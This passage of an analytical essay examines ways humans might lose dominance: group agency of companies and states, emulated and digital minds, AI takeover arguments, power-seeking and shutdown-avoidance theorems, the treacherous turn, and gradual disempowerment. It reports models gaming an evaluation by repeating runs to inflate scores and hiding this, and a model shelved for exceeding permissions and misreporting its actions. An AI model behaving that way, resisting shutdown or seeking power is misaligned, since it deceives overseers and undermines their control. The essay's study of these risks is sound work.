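Yang and Zhai describe humans and AI systems built to survive as two species competing for finite resources, but they don't model this competition. They doubt such systems will be common, because a machine that works for its own survival is risky and of little use to a buyer. They expect most AI systems to act for the people or groups that own them. In that case, a person who loses land or water to a machine loses it to the machine's owner.

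## Companies, states, copied minds and altered humans

Powerful machines are usually owned by companies or states, which also make most of the large decisions about fuels, minerals, fisheries and rivers. If these organisations are agents in their own right, humans may already share the dominant position with them. That depends on whether an organisation can have goals that its members lack, and whether its members can stop it.

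### How a group can hold a view that no member holds

A group agent is an organisation, such as a company or state, that forms goals and acts on them as a unit. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit describe the discursive dilemma, a voting problem that shows how a group's view can differ from its members' views. In one example, three employees who own a company together must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss of pay.

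| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each employee reasons correctly and rejects the sacrifice, yet each premise has the support of two of the three. If they vote on the conclusion, the company rejects the sacrifice and contradicts itself, because it has accepted three premises that together imply the sacrifice should be made. If a chair instead takes a vote on each premise and adopts the conclusion that follows, the company makes a sacrifice that all of its owners oppose.

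List and Pettit also proved a general result about groups that must judge two separate propositions and whether both are true. No procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group views if it accepts any combination of rational individual views, gives every member equal weight and treats every proposition in the same way. Majority voting on each proposition meets these three conditions, so it cannot provide that guarantee.

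A group can therefore follow its members on every question and risk contradicting itself, or stay consistent and sometimes overrule them. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) argues that groups with a purpose cannot avoid this choice, because their past decisions accumulate. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it decides in September whether to cut other spending, its earlier votes may commit it to cuts that most members oppose, unless it revises one of those votes. Pettit concludes that a group that keeps its views consistent over time has a mind of its own, though he denies that it has a collective consciousness.

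*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) gives three conditions for agency. An agent represents how things are, represents how it would like them to be, and can act on both. List thinks that firms and states meet these conditions. Pedestrians on a street do not meet them as a group, and neither do workers on strike, who cooperate but remain separate agents. His main evidence is that economists and political scientists explain what firms and states do by treating them as rational agents. If the best explanations need group agents, he argues, we should provisionally accept that group agents exist.

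Others doubt that the dilemma supports this. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test that found no discontinuity between groups' attitudes and their members' attitudes. It concludes that the dilemma is a problem for people who design institutions and isn't evidence about group minds. Members can also vote strategically. If employee A falsely denied that the danger was serious, that premise would lose its majority, and the company would reject the sacrifice, as all three employees want.

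The example shows that a group's view can differ from its members' views, but members who see a bad result coming can often prevent it. The three employees could also meet the next day and reverse the decision. This is harder in a large organisation. List retells Pettit's example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppy procedures throughout the company, but the courts never held any individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm.

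### Whether people have already given up control

In *The Handover* (2023), the political theorist David Runciman argues that people have lived with powerful artificial agents for centuries. He begins with Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), which describes the state as an "artificial man" that people build for their own protection. On Runciman's reading, Hobbes's state is powerful because it acts on a scale no individual can match, though it is no more intelligent than its members. It is supposed to work whether clever people or fools are in charge.

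Modern states date from the seventeenth century, and modern corporations from the eighteenth and nineteenth. Runciman thinks they spread because people could reproduce the same basic design in places as different as Denmark and South Korea. He credits them with much of the growth in wealth and life expectancy over the past two centuries, and blames them for global wars, colonial exploitation and environmental damage. He uses "handover" to mean both the control people have already given to states and corporations and any they may give to AI.

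His account fits ordinary experience. Usually only an organisation can overrule another organisation, so someone who objects to a dam needs a court, a party or a campaign group to take up the objection.

The usual reply is that organisations rely on human minds. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on the AI alignment site Arbital, points out that a company thinks no faster than its staff and often plans worse than its cleverest employee. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands of people who voted on their moves. Companies do much better at work that people can divide up, such as designing an airliner.

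Employees also have their own interests. Managers who had a rival's chief executive murdered would risk prison, while much of the benefit would go to other people. According to Arbital, even a tobacco company consists of people who might balk at a plan that would kill them. Companies also face rivals, governments and trading partners whose staff are just as quick and clever as their own.

In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace observes that the standard argument for expecting AI to seize control seems to apply to companies too. Companies pursue goals, exceed any individual's abilities and seek power, but people mostly keep the resulting problems in check. One possible answer is that the humans inside a company can partly restrain it. Grace replies that the argument about AI must then state this difference explicitly.

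*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* objects that companies are the wrong test, because the governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company. The objection is a good one, since governments control the police and courts that restrain companies, and some have killed millions of their own citizens even though every official and soldier involved was human. A human workforce does little to protect the people an organisation targets. It protects humans as a class better, because a government needs soldiers to obey and officials to turn up for work, and it can fall when enough of them stop.

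The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, counts nations and corporations as human for a similar reason. Human abilities limit them and human values guide them, in ways that would not hold for a fully non-human corporation. This seems the best description of the present. Companies and states are agents that can overrule almost any individual, but they cannot yet overrule humans as a group. Humans remain dominant mainly through organisations that no single person controls.

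### When AI does the organisation's work

The reply to Runciman weakens as AI systems replace an organisation's staff. List distinguishes constituting an agent from causing one to exist. People constitute a company, so it cannot act unless some of them act. They only cause an AI system to exist, and once it is running it may need little or no human input. If AI systems took over its jobs one by one, a company could pass from the first condition to the second while keeping the same name, property and legal rights.

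Several of the restraints would weaken along the way. A strike would no longer halt the work, and prison would not deter software. There might be no one to refuse an unlawful order or tell a journalist about it, unless the AI did. Inefficiency would also limit the organisation less than it does now. Arbital notes that an AI could run faster than people and add copies of itself that cooperate perfectly, whereas a company that wants more thinking done has to hire people who misunderstand one another. Human owners, directors and regulators might remain, but they would have to understand what the organisation was doing in time to change it.

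List proposes that regulators permit powerful organisations and autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if somebody is fit to bear responsibility. Either the organisation or system itself must be able to make moral judgements, get the relevant information and control its choices, or, in the case of AI, legal representatives must take on the responsibility. This would make it harder for a company to escape blame by pointing to an algorithm. But liability determines who pays after a harm and doesn't let anyone reverse the decision, so a rule meant to protect human control would also have to require a working way to stop the system.

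Runciman worries that states, corporations and AI systems may have more in common with each other than with people, and may cooperate in ways that exclude people. According to Kirkus Reviews (2023), he thinks AI is unlikely to take control of the world without the corporations and governments that people have already given so much power. An AI that acted through a state would start with an army, tax revenue and a population used to obeying, so it would have much less to seize.

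### Emulated people

Software workers might also be copies of human minds. Whole-brain emulation means scanning a particular brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer. Nobody has done this with a human brain. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) assumes emulation becomes cheap and uses standard economics to work out what would follow. An emulated person, which he calls an em, has the original human's memories and mental habits, but their experiences diverge from the moment of copying.

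An employer could train one em for a job and then copy it a million times, so the supply of workers would no longer depend on births or schooling. As long as a copy earned more than its computer cost to run, someone would profit from making another, and competition between copies would push wages down. Hanson estimates that once about 1,000 scanned people were competing for jobs, and about 1,000 useful adjustments could be made to their minds, almost all wages would fall to no more than about four times the cost of the hardware and utilities. Factories could produce workers as fast as they produce machines, and the economy might double every few weeks.

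Biological humans could not compete for jobs at those wages. Hanson expects them to live comfortably at the edges of em society, most of them on their investments in the em economy, according to a passage quoted in an Econlib (2016) review. The reviewer calls it bizarre to describe such people as marginalised. A second Econlib (2016) post objects to Hanson's lurid description of "sidelined" humans who earn nothing, arguing that they would enjoy immense prosperity.

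Both descriptions can be true. Suppose the economy doubles every month and a retired human spends all the returns on their investments, so their capital stays the same. They might live better than any billionaire does today, but after a year their share of the world's capital would have fallen to about one four-thousandth of what it was. The slower depositor in Hardin's bank also lost share, though here nobody has taken anything from the retiree.

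Ems' speed would make it harder for humans to object. Hanson expects a typical em to run about a thousand times faster than a human brain, so if a person took a day to answer a proposal, the em would experience a wait of almost three years. Human savings would also depend on em institutions continuing to protect them. Hanson says that instability in em civilisation would limit how long biological humans could expect to live. Extrapolating roughly from earlier eras, he estimates that the em era would last only a year or two of calendar time.

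Hanson also assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulation arrived. They have advanced much faster than emulation since he wrote, so his order of events now looks unlikely. His argument about wages doesn't depend on that order, because it requires only workers that are cheap to copy. His reasons for optimism are harder to apply to other kinds of AI. Ems would begin with human memories and attachments, which might make them reluctant to dispossess the people they came from. An AI system that wasn't copied from a person might have no such reluctance.

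### Digital minds with claims on resources

Copied minds could also displace people by having a strong claim to a share of what people own. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider machine minds that have experiences and desires, whether or not they are copies of humans. They call a mind a super-beneficiary if it can turn resources into well-being more efficiently than any human can.

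Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which the energy needed to keep one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then support 120 times as much digital life as human life, which would be a powerful argument for giving it to the digital minds when energy was scarce. Digital minds could also reproduce as fast as factories could build hardware. Shulman and Bostrom warn that wages might fall too low for humans or outdated digital minds to survive on, and that rapid population growth would make requests for public support effectively unlimited, since every increase in aid could support more minds that need it.

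*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that the original paper seems to confuse one mind that benefits more than any human with a large number of minds that together outweigh humans. The distinction matters in ethics because a single extraordinary claim may need a different answer from a billion ordinary ones. It matters less for human control, because a billion ordinary claimants could leave people with little even if none of them deserved more than a person does.

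If every digital mind had a vote, anyone who could afford enough hardware could win an election by making copies. Hanson thinks one vote per emulated mind would work badly and suggests weighting votes by speed, which would leave biological humans with very little influence. Much would depend on whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice, which Shulman and Bostrom leave open. If a million copies counted as one person, they might have to share one vote, but if each counted as a new person, humans could lose control through a lawful election.

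Such moral claims depend partly on whether machines can have experiences, and Shulman and Bostrom assume that suitably designed ones can. If machines cannot, they have a weaker claim to public support, but they could still compete with people for land and electricity.

### Altered humans and more intelligent animals

Genetic selection, gene editing, drugs or brain implants might produce people far more capable than anyone alive today. Carlsmith argues that we should treat new biological agents, including human ones, with similar caution to machines more intelligent than people. But enhanced people would be slower rivals than machines, since a child with edited genes would still take about twenty years to grow up and could not make copies of itself.

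Altering an existing brain may also be harder than designing a new mind. Shulman and Bostrom write that changing a human's capacity for pleasure might take surgery or extensive drug treatment, whereas designers could build that capacity into a digital mind from the start. They add that radical changes to a person's psychology could destroy personal identity. Both difficulties probably apply to large increases in intelligence too.

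If enhanced people came to make all the important decisions, it would be unclear whether humans had lost the dominant position. Enhanced people would be human by descent, but perhaps not by psychology if their aims had become unrecognisable to people like us. Ems, or copied human minds, could be human by psychology but not by descent, since they would have human memories and habits but no human biology.

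A more useful question is what unaltered people could still do. If enhancement were cheap and nearly everyone chose it over a century, the dominant class would change much as it already does when one generation replaces another. If a few thousand families kept enhancement to themselves and built institutions that only they controlled, most humans would lose any say, even though the dominant agents might all be *Homo sapiens*. This could still fairly be called human dominance, since small elites ruled many past societies.

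Enhanced and unaltered people would also need almost the same things, so by Chesson's condition even a small advantage could let one group exclude the other. But the two groups could have children together, so the unaltered might be absorbed into the enhanced population, as some Neanderthals may have been absorbed into our population.

Animals with enhanced intelligence are a more remote possibility. Carlsmith notes that people already breed and genetically modify animals, but these animals cannot learn, plan or communicate as humans do. If humans owe their success mainly to learning from one another, better reasoning alone might not change much. The animals would also have to become better at learning from one another, and would then need many generations or a great deal of human teaching to acquire a technology. This would happen on land that people control, giving people plenty of time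 to respond.

The table compares these candidates with AI systems in general. It leaves out alien civilisations, which would not depend on people. The entries are judgements rather than measurements. Companies and states that run on AI deserve particular attention because they would combine the speed of software with the property and legal powers that organisations already have.

| Candidate | Goals of its own | Dependence on people | Overlap with human needs | Speed of growth |
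|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and states with human staff | Partly, though members shape them and can often change them | Very high | High, including land, fuels, minerals and water | Usually years or decades |
| Companies and states that run on AI | Yes, and members may be unable to correct them | Low if machines also maintain the hardware | High, especially for land and electricity | Limited mainly by hardware and money |
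| Emulated people | Those of the original person at first | High until ems can build and repair their own hardware | Electricity, land and metals, but not food | An economy that doubles every few weeks, in Hanson's model |
| Other AI systems | Depends on training, and may differ from what their makers intended | High while people supply power, chips and repairs | Electricity, land and metals, but not food | Fast copying wherever hardware is available |
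| Enhanced humans | Human at first, though they could diverge | High at first, since they need parents, teachers and existing institutions | Almost complete | About a generation for genetic changes, less for implants |
| More intelligent animals | Yes | Very high | High for food and habitat | Limited by the breeding rate of the species |

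## How a more intelligent AI could take control

An AI system might also take the dominant position for itself, without working for a company or descending from a human mind. Most people who expect a takeover rely on some version of one argument, which begins with the position of humans among the apes:

1. Humans control what happens to gorillas and chimpanzees because of cognitive advantages, and not because of physical strength.
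2. People may build AI systems with a larger cognitive advantage over humans than humans have over other apes.
3. Power, in forms such as money, computers and authority, helps an agent reach almost any goal.
4. An AI system that can plan, and whose goals differ from what its makers intended, would therefore seek power that nobody meant to give it.
5. Some such systems would succeed, and humans would lose the final say.

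The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could set off an "intelligence explosion" that left people far behind. He thought such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* explained at length why it might not be docile. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the name "gorilla problem" to the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy among much more intelligent machines.

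The AI researcher Richard Ngo called his version the second species argument in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). He argued that people will build superintelligent systems that act autonomously on large-scale goals, that these goals will conflict with human ones, and that the systems will end up controlling humanity's future. Unlike Good's argument, Ngo's doesn't depend on machines improving machines.

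### Whether intelligence brings power

Carlsmith finds the comparison with apes suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled the fate of mice. He adds that a human without help or education would probably fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Both points fit the cultural explanation of human dominance, in which intelligence helps mainly when many individuals pool what they learn. But they offer little reassurance about AI because, as Carlsmith notes, non-human agents could also form groups and use technology.

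Steven Pinker has attributed human success partly to reasoning, but he doubts that this explanation extends to machines. In a 2026 open letter, he objected that predictions of doom treat intelligence as an amount of power that increases from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. He argued that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

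The essayist Scott Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that nobody has a compelling reason to expect progress to stop just below the human level. He cited studies finding that rats, primates and birds that are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. Similarly, the AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills. Alexander also noted that in 2022 Pinker had doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two, which GPT-4 then did easily.

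Alexander makes the better case on whether machines can exceed people in general intelligence. Pinker's point about experiments is harder to dismiss, because a machine that reasoned perfectly about a new drug would still have to wait for cells to grow and patients to respond, and the delay would give people time to notice what it was doing. But if people overcame other species by planning better than they could, as Pinker holds, a machine that made plans faster than governments could react would have a similar advantage over people.

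In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate intelligence from power more sharply. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that humans owe theirs mainly to technology. Human brains have changed little since the Stone Age, while human power has grown enormously. AI is another technology that people can use, so a rogue AI would face people equipped with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also think some important tasks leave little room for superhuman performance, and predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

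This is a good objection to scenarios in which a single AI faces people who have no defences. It works only if the AI systems people use for defence are on their side, and if people can nearly keep up at the tasks that bring power. They may not be able to in computer security. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that models are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems. He expects agents to be able to reach all but the most secure infrastructure, which would let them affect much of the world without a body.

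### How large the advantage could become

Computers don't have the same physical limits as human brains. Carlsmith notes that a neuron can fire at most hundreds of times a second, while a modern computer chip can run about two billion cycles. Nerve signals travel at up to hundreds of metres a second, and optical signals in a computer network can travel about a million times faster. A brain must also fit inside a skull, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. These differences don't measure intelligence, since even a pocket calculator is faster than a neuron, but they make it unlikely that human brains are close to the best that physics allows.

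How quickly machines could gain a large advantage depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose that doubling an AI system's research ability lets it work twice as fast. If each doubling takes 1.6 times as much work as the one before, it will take 0.8 times as long. If each takes 2.4 times as much work, it will take 1.2 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings would take about four and a half years in the first case and about twenty-six in the second. Only the first case is an explosion, because each doubling takes less time than the one before.

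The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that improvement in AI will probably slow down, because researchers usually find the easy ideas first. Keeping computer chips improving at their historical pace, for example, took about eighteen times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that a process can go only as fast as its slowest essential step, so faster thinking would not help much if experiments or chip factories became the bottleneck. He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, as in computer chess.

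These are serious reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion that takes days or weeks, but weaker reasons to doubt that machines will ever gain a large advantage. Twenty-six years of slowing improvement would still produce a system about a thousand times as capable at research as the first. Carlsmith's and Ngo's arguments both assume that machines gain a large advantage, but not that they gain it through an explosion.

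AI systems have already done work that generations of mathematicians could not. Alexander mentions that an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with a colleague, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. Even if some of the method came from people, no human team of that size could have formed, shared its results and finished within four days. If humans became dominant by pooling knowledge, this ability to coordinate matters at least as much to whether AI could displace them as the difficulty of the theorem does.

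Inventing better AI matters more for Good's intelligence explosion, but the results there are weaker. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on specialised processors to invent a way of improving a language model after its initial training. It compared the results with a recent method devised by humans, which neither model had seen, in which an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

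GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but its technique made training much slower. After Epoch adjusted for the slowdown and excluded gains that broke the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement. Newer models that were probably trained on the human paper also failed to match its result fully, which suggests that they had trouble both finding ideas and carrying them out.

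The test set a high standard, since it measured the models against a published success, and many human researchers with the same budget might have failed too. It also covered only one problem. But an earlier experiment, described in *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), had a similar result. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents six days and the central questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6. Among other faults, the agents misjudged the standard for publication and were poor at abandoning failed approaches.

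The weakness extends to ordinary office work. Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch tried six models on tasks from its own work and found that none met the standard it expects of an employee. Pachocki's partial explanation is that current training methods generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than ones that are hard to measure. A computer can check a proof, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a research question is worth asking or whether an ally will keep a promise.

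These failures may not last long. OpenAI says its AI agents do three days of work for every day that its human researchers do (Kahn, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, 2026). The evaluation group METR concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty et al., *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Based on internal results at OpenAI, Pachocki strongly expects that the current speed of progress could continue until AI systems largely drive their own development.

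An AI system would not need to overcome every weakness before taking control. Pachocki argues that it would be very useful or very dangerous once it surpassed enough human abilities. In *An Alien Mind*, a response to Pachocki's essay with the same main title, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) adds that a system does not already have to be better than humans at everything to make itself so.

### Why different goals could lead to power

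Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied it to AI in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Bostrom later listed five goals that would be useful to most agents: staying in existence, keeping their present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology and acquiring resources. Russell's example is a robot told to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it has no survival instinct.

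Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of part of this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a small example, an agent can accept shutdown, which leads permanently to outcome A, or stay on and choose one of three other permanent outcomes:

shut down → A

stay on → B, C or D

Suppose the agent's goal gives the four outcomes rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 5, in any of 24 possible orders. A, the outcome of shutdown, has the highest reward in six of them, so an agent that plans perfectly accepts shutdown in those six and stays on in the other eighteen. Any four different numbers would give the same result. If staying on led to 99 outcomes instead of three, the agent would stay on for 99% of the possible orders.

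Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as roughly the average reward an agent could get from it across many possible goals. If each outcome's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, the shutdown branch gives an average reward of 0.5. The other branch gives an average of 0.75, because the agent can choose the best of three outcomes.

Their theorem generalises the example. Suppose one action leads to a set of lasting outcomes, and another leads to a larger set that includes an equivalent copy of the first. If we shuffle any goal's rewards among the possible states of the world in every way, at least as many of the resulting goals will favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

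The proof assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe them fully and that it follows the best possible plan. It also assumes that rewards depend on the state of the world and that the agent cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. An impatient agent might accept shutdown for a moderate reward now instead of waiting for a better one.

Real AI systems violate several of these assumptions. The theorem also counts goals by shuffling rewards, which is not how AI systems get their goals. Training favours goals that led to good behaviour in training, and those might be among the minority for which shutdown is best. Turner later criticised using the result as evidence about trained systems. The theorem shows that a preference for keeping options open needs no special motive, but it does not show how often training produces that preference.

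In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test Bostrom's list on an agent with randomly chosen desires. He found that such an agent would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more options later. He found no general tendency towards the other items on the list, such as survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. Gallow concluded that instrumental convergence at best weakly supports Bostrom's claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

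Gallow and Turner agree more than their papers' titles suggest, since both find a tendency to keep options open. Money and computing power usually increase an agent's options, so an agent with this tendency will often want them. But a failed attempt to seize control could leave the agent with no options. Suppose an AI system can achieve 30% of what it wants by staying within its limits, all of it if a takeover succeeds, and none of it if a takeover fails. On average, it gains by attempting a takeover only if the chance of success is above 30%.

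A system in this position would have a reason to behave well while it was weak and to try to take control only once it was more likely to succeed. Bostrom called this change in behaviour a treacherous turn. If such a turn is possible, a long record of obedience from weak systems is only limited evidence of how stronger ones would behave.

### Whether people can choose what the machine wants

People control much of the process that produces AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans. Carlsmith considers this difference a more important objection to the ape comparison than the example of the mice. If chimpanzees could have chosen what humans would want, they might have had nothing to fear from our greater intelligence.

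However, controlling the training process does not guarantee the result. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans still invented contraception. Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step many times using vast computing power, and the results of their largest training runs sometimes surprise them. They cannot fully describe the overall behaviour of the resulting system.

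Pachocki identifies two main methods of training a system to be aligned. In the first, developers reward actions that fit a written set of principles, usually with another AI model as the judge. This works well on average but can fail in situations unlike those in training. In the second, developers use carefully chosen text to encourage the system to think in an aligned way. Later training on very hard tasks can undermine this, because the system may learn to bend good-sounding reasoning to fit whatever goal it has to achieve.

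In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October (CNA, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether it did only what it had permission to do, and the other tested whether it reported its actions accurately.

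In a related failure on Epoch's test of AI research, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance variation would make their methods look better. Their records show they recognised that this would falsely inflate their scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not mention the repeated runs, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion.

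These cases of models exceeding an assignment or exaggerating a result are evidence that current methods do not reliably produce the behaviour developers want, including in the most capable models. But such behaviour is very different from seeking power over people, and it doesn't show that the models have lasting goals of their own, which the argument that AI could take control also requires.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is also evidence that a company can find a fault in a model and decide not to release it. But only three weeks earlier, Pachocki had described GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, so alignment can evidently get worse from one model to the next. He also reports that developers can rely less and less on monitoring a model's reasoning to catch such problems.

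Pachocki believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep scaling up at maximum speed for much longer. His view deserves some weight because a slowdown would hurt his own employer's business. His judgement concerns the next few years and does not imply that alignment is impossible. He expects AI systems to help with the research, and he hopes developers will voluntarily slow down until they agree on safety standards.

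### One AI or many

Pachocki expects some AI agents to pursue their own objectives and to gain human help by bargaining, trickery or blackmail. Carlsmith compares a power-seeking AI with contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or resist containment. The AI would do both, and it might be better at planning than the people trying to contain it.

A decisive strategic advantage, in Bostrom's terms, is a lead large enough for one agent to overcome all others combined. He argued that a project could gain one if AI improved so quickly that its rivals had no time to catch up. The size of the lead depends on both the head start and the speed of progress. Suppose ten projects follow the same path and one is six months ahead of the rest. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as each rival, which is far too little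 to overcome all nine together. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable as each rival and about seven times as capable as all nine combined, assuming their capabilities add up.

An agent with a large lead might still not use it to take control. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to take over the world. Bostrom argued that an AI system would have fewer reasons to hold back, because its goals might have no limit and it would not have to worry about its own officials refusing to cooperate.

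Other researchers expect slower progress and many competitors. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano predicted that the world economy would double in size over four years before it first doubled in a single year. Weaker AI systems would already have transformed the economy by the time a very powerful one appeared, and its developer's rivals would have systems nearly as good. Current conditions look more like this than like a race with one runaway leader. For example, the top two models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities come from different companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

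Competition among AI systems makes it less likely that one of them will overpower everyone, but it does not by itself keep humans dominant. Several systems could each gain some power and together leave people with very little. They might share faults because their makers trained them in similar ways. They could also compete fiercely with one another while agreeing that none of them should answer to humans, much as rival human states compete without giving chimpanzees any authority.

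Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary caution to prevent much of this. They argue that an AI system will have to prove itself reliable in less important work before anyone lets it make critical decisions. Such trials would catch most faulty systems, including many whose mistakes could do serious damage. They would be less effective against a system that understood the process and behaved well until it had passed. They would also do little if companies cut them short for fear of losing customers to a rival.

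### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The premises concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
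|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways with a high impact, such as more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
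| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% in 2021, then raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. The last premise concerns whether the outcome would destroy humanity's long-term potential, so it doesn't affect whether humans would remain dominant. Without it, his original numbers give a 5.4% chance that humans would be permanently displaced this way.

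The evidence from 2026 is most relevant to the first two premises. Companies are openly trying to build such systems, and the first premise would be false only if the remaining weaknesses persisted for more than four decades. If both premises were certain and Carlsmith's other numbers stayed the same, the chance of permanent displacement would roughly double, to 10.4%. But the other numbers might change, because researchers would have less time to learn how to align capable systems if they arrived in the 2020s or 2030s.

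After that change, most of the disagreement is about whether alignment is hard and whether people would fail to stop harmful power-seeking before it became permanent. Carlsmith gave each of these premises a 40% probability. The chance of displacement would be about 42% if each were 80%, and less than 1% if each were 10%. No experiment has measured either probability, and the failures of GPT-6.1 Astra and the Epoch models are consistent with a wide range of values.

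Multiplying probabilities can also mislead, because people tend to avoid giving extreme probabilities. Dividing an argument into more steps can therefore lower the result even if nothing else has changed. Carlsmith warns about such problems and calls his estimate highly unstable. His estimate also covers only disempowerment that AI systems impose on people after people have lost control of them. It excludes other routes to displacement, such as people giving up control willingly or machines doing exactly what a few owners want.

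## How AI could displace people through work, markets and government

People could lose their dominant position even if no AI system tried to take it and every system did exactly what its operator asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and songs, religions and political ideas need people to repeat them. If AI could fill all these roles more cheaply, institutions would have much less reason to serve people.

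### Why institutions need people

People influence institutions openly when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose one product over another. They also have influence because institutions need them. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and for most of the past century about 60% of national output went to pay for labour. People can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas are paid to supply it, and because the buyers earn money from useful work of their own. If AI did most of the work, less money would go to workers, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want.

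Each step toward replacing people with AI could make sense to whoever took it. A company that checks every decision its AI makes may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Employers have to pay payroll taxes and provide safe conditions for human workers but not for software. Students may avoid professions they expect AI to take over, which would leave fewer skilled people and give employers another reason to use AI.

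Governments would face similar incentives. A state funded by taxes on wages has an incentive to keep its citizens educated and healthy. Automation would weaken that incentive and make the state less dependent on obedient soldiers and officials. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass and even what existing laws meant.

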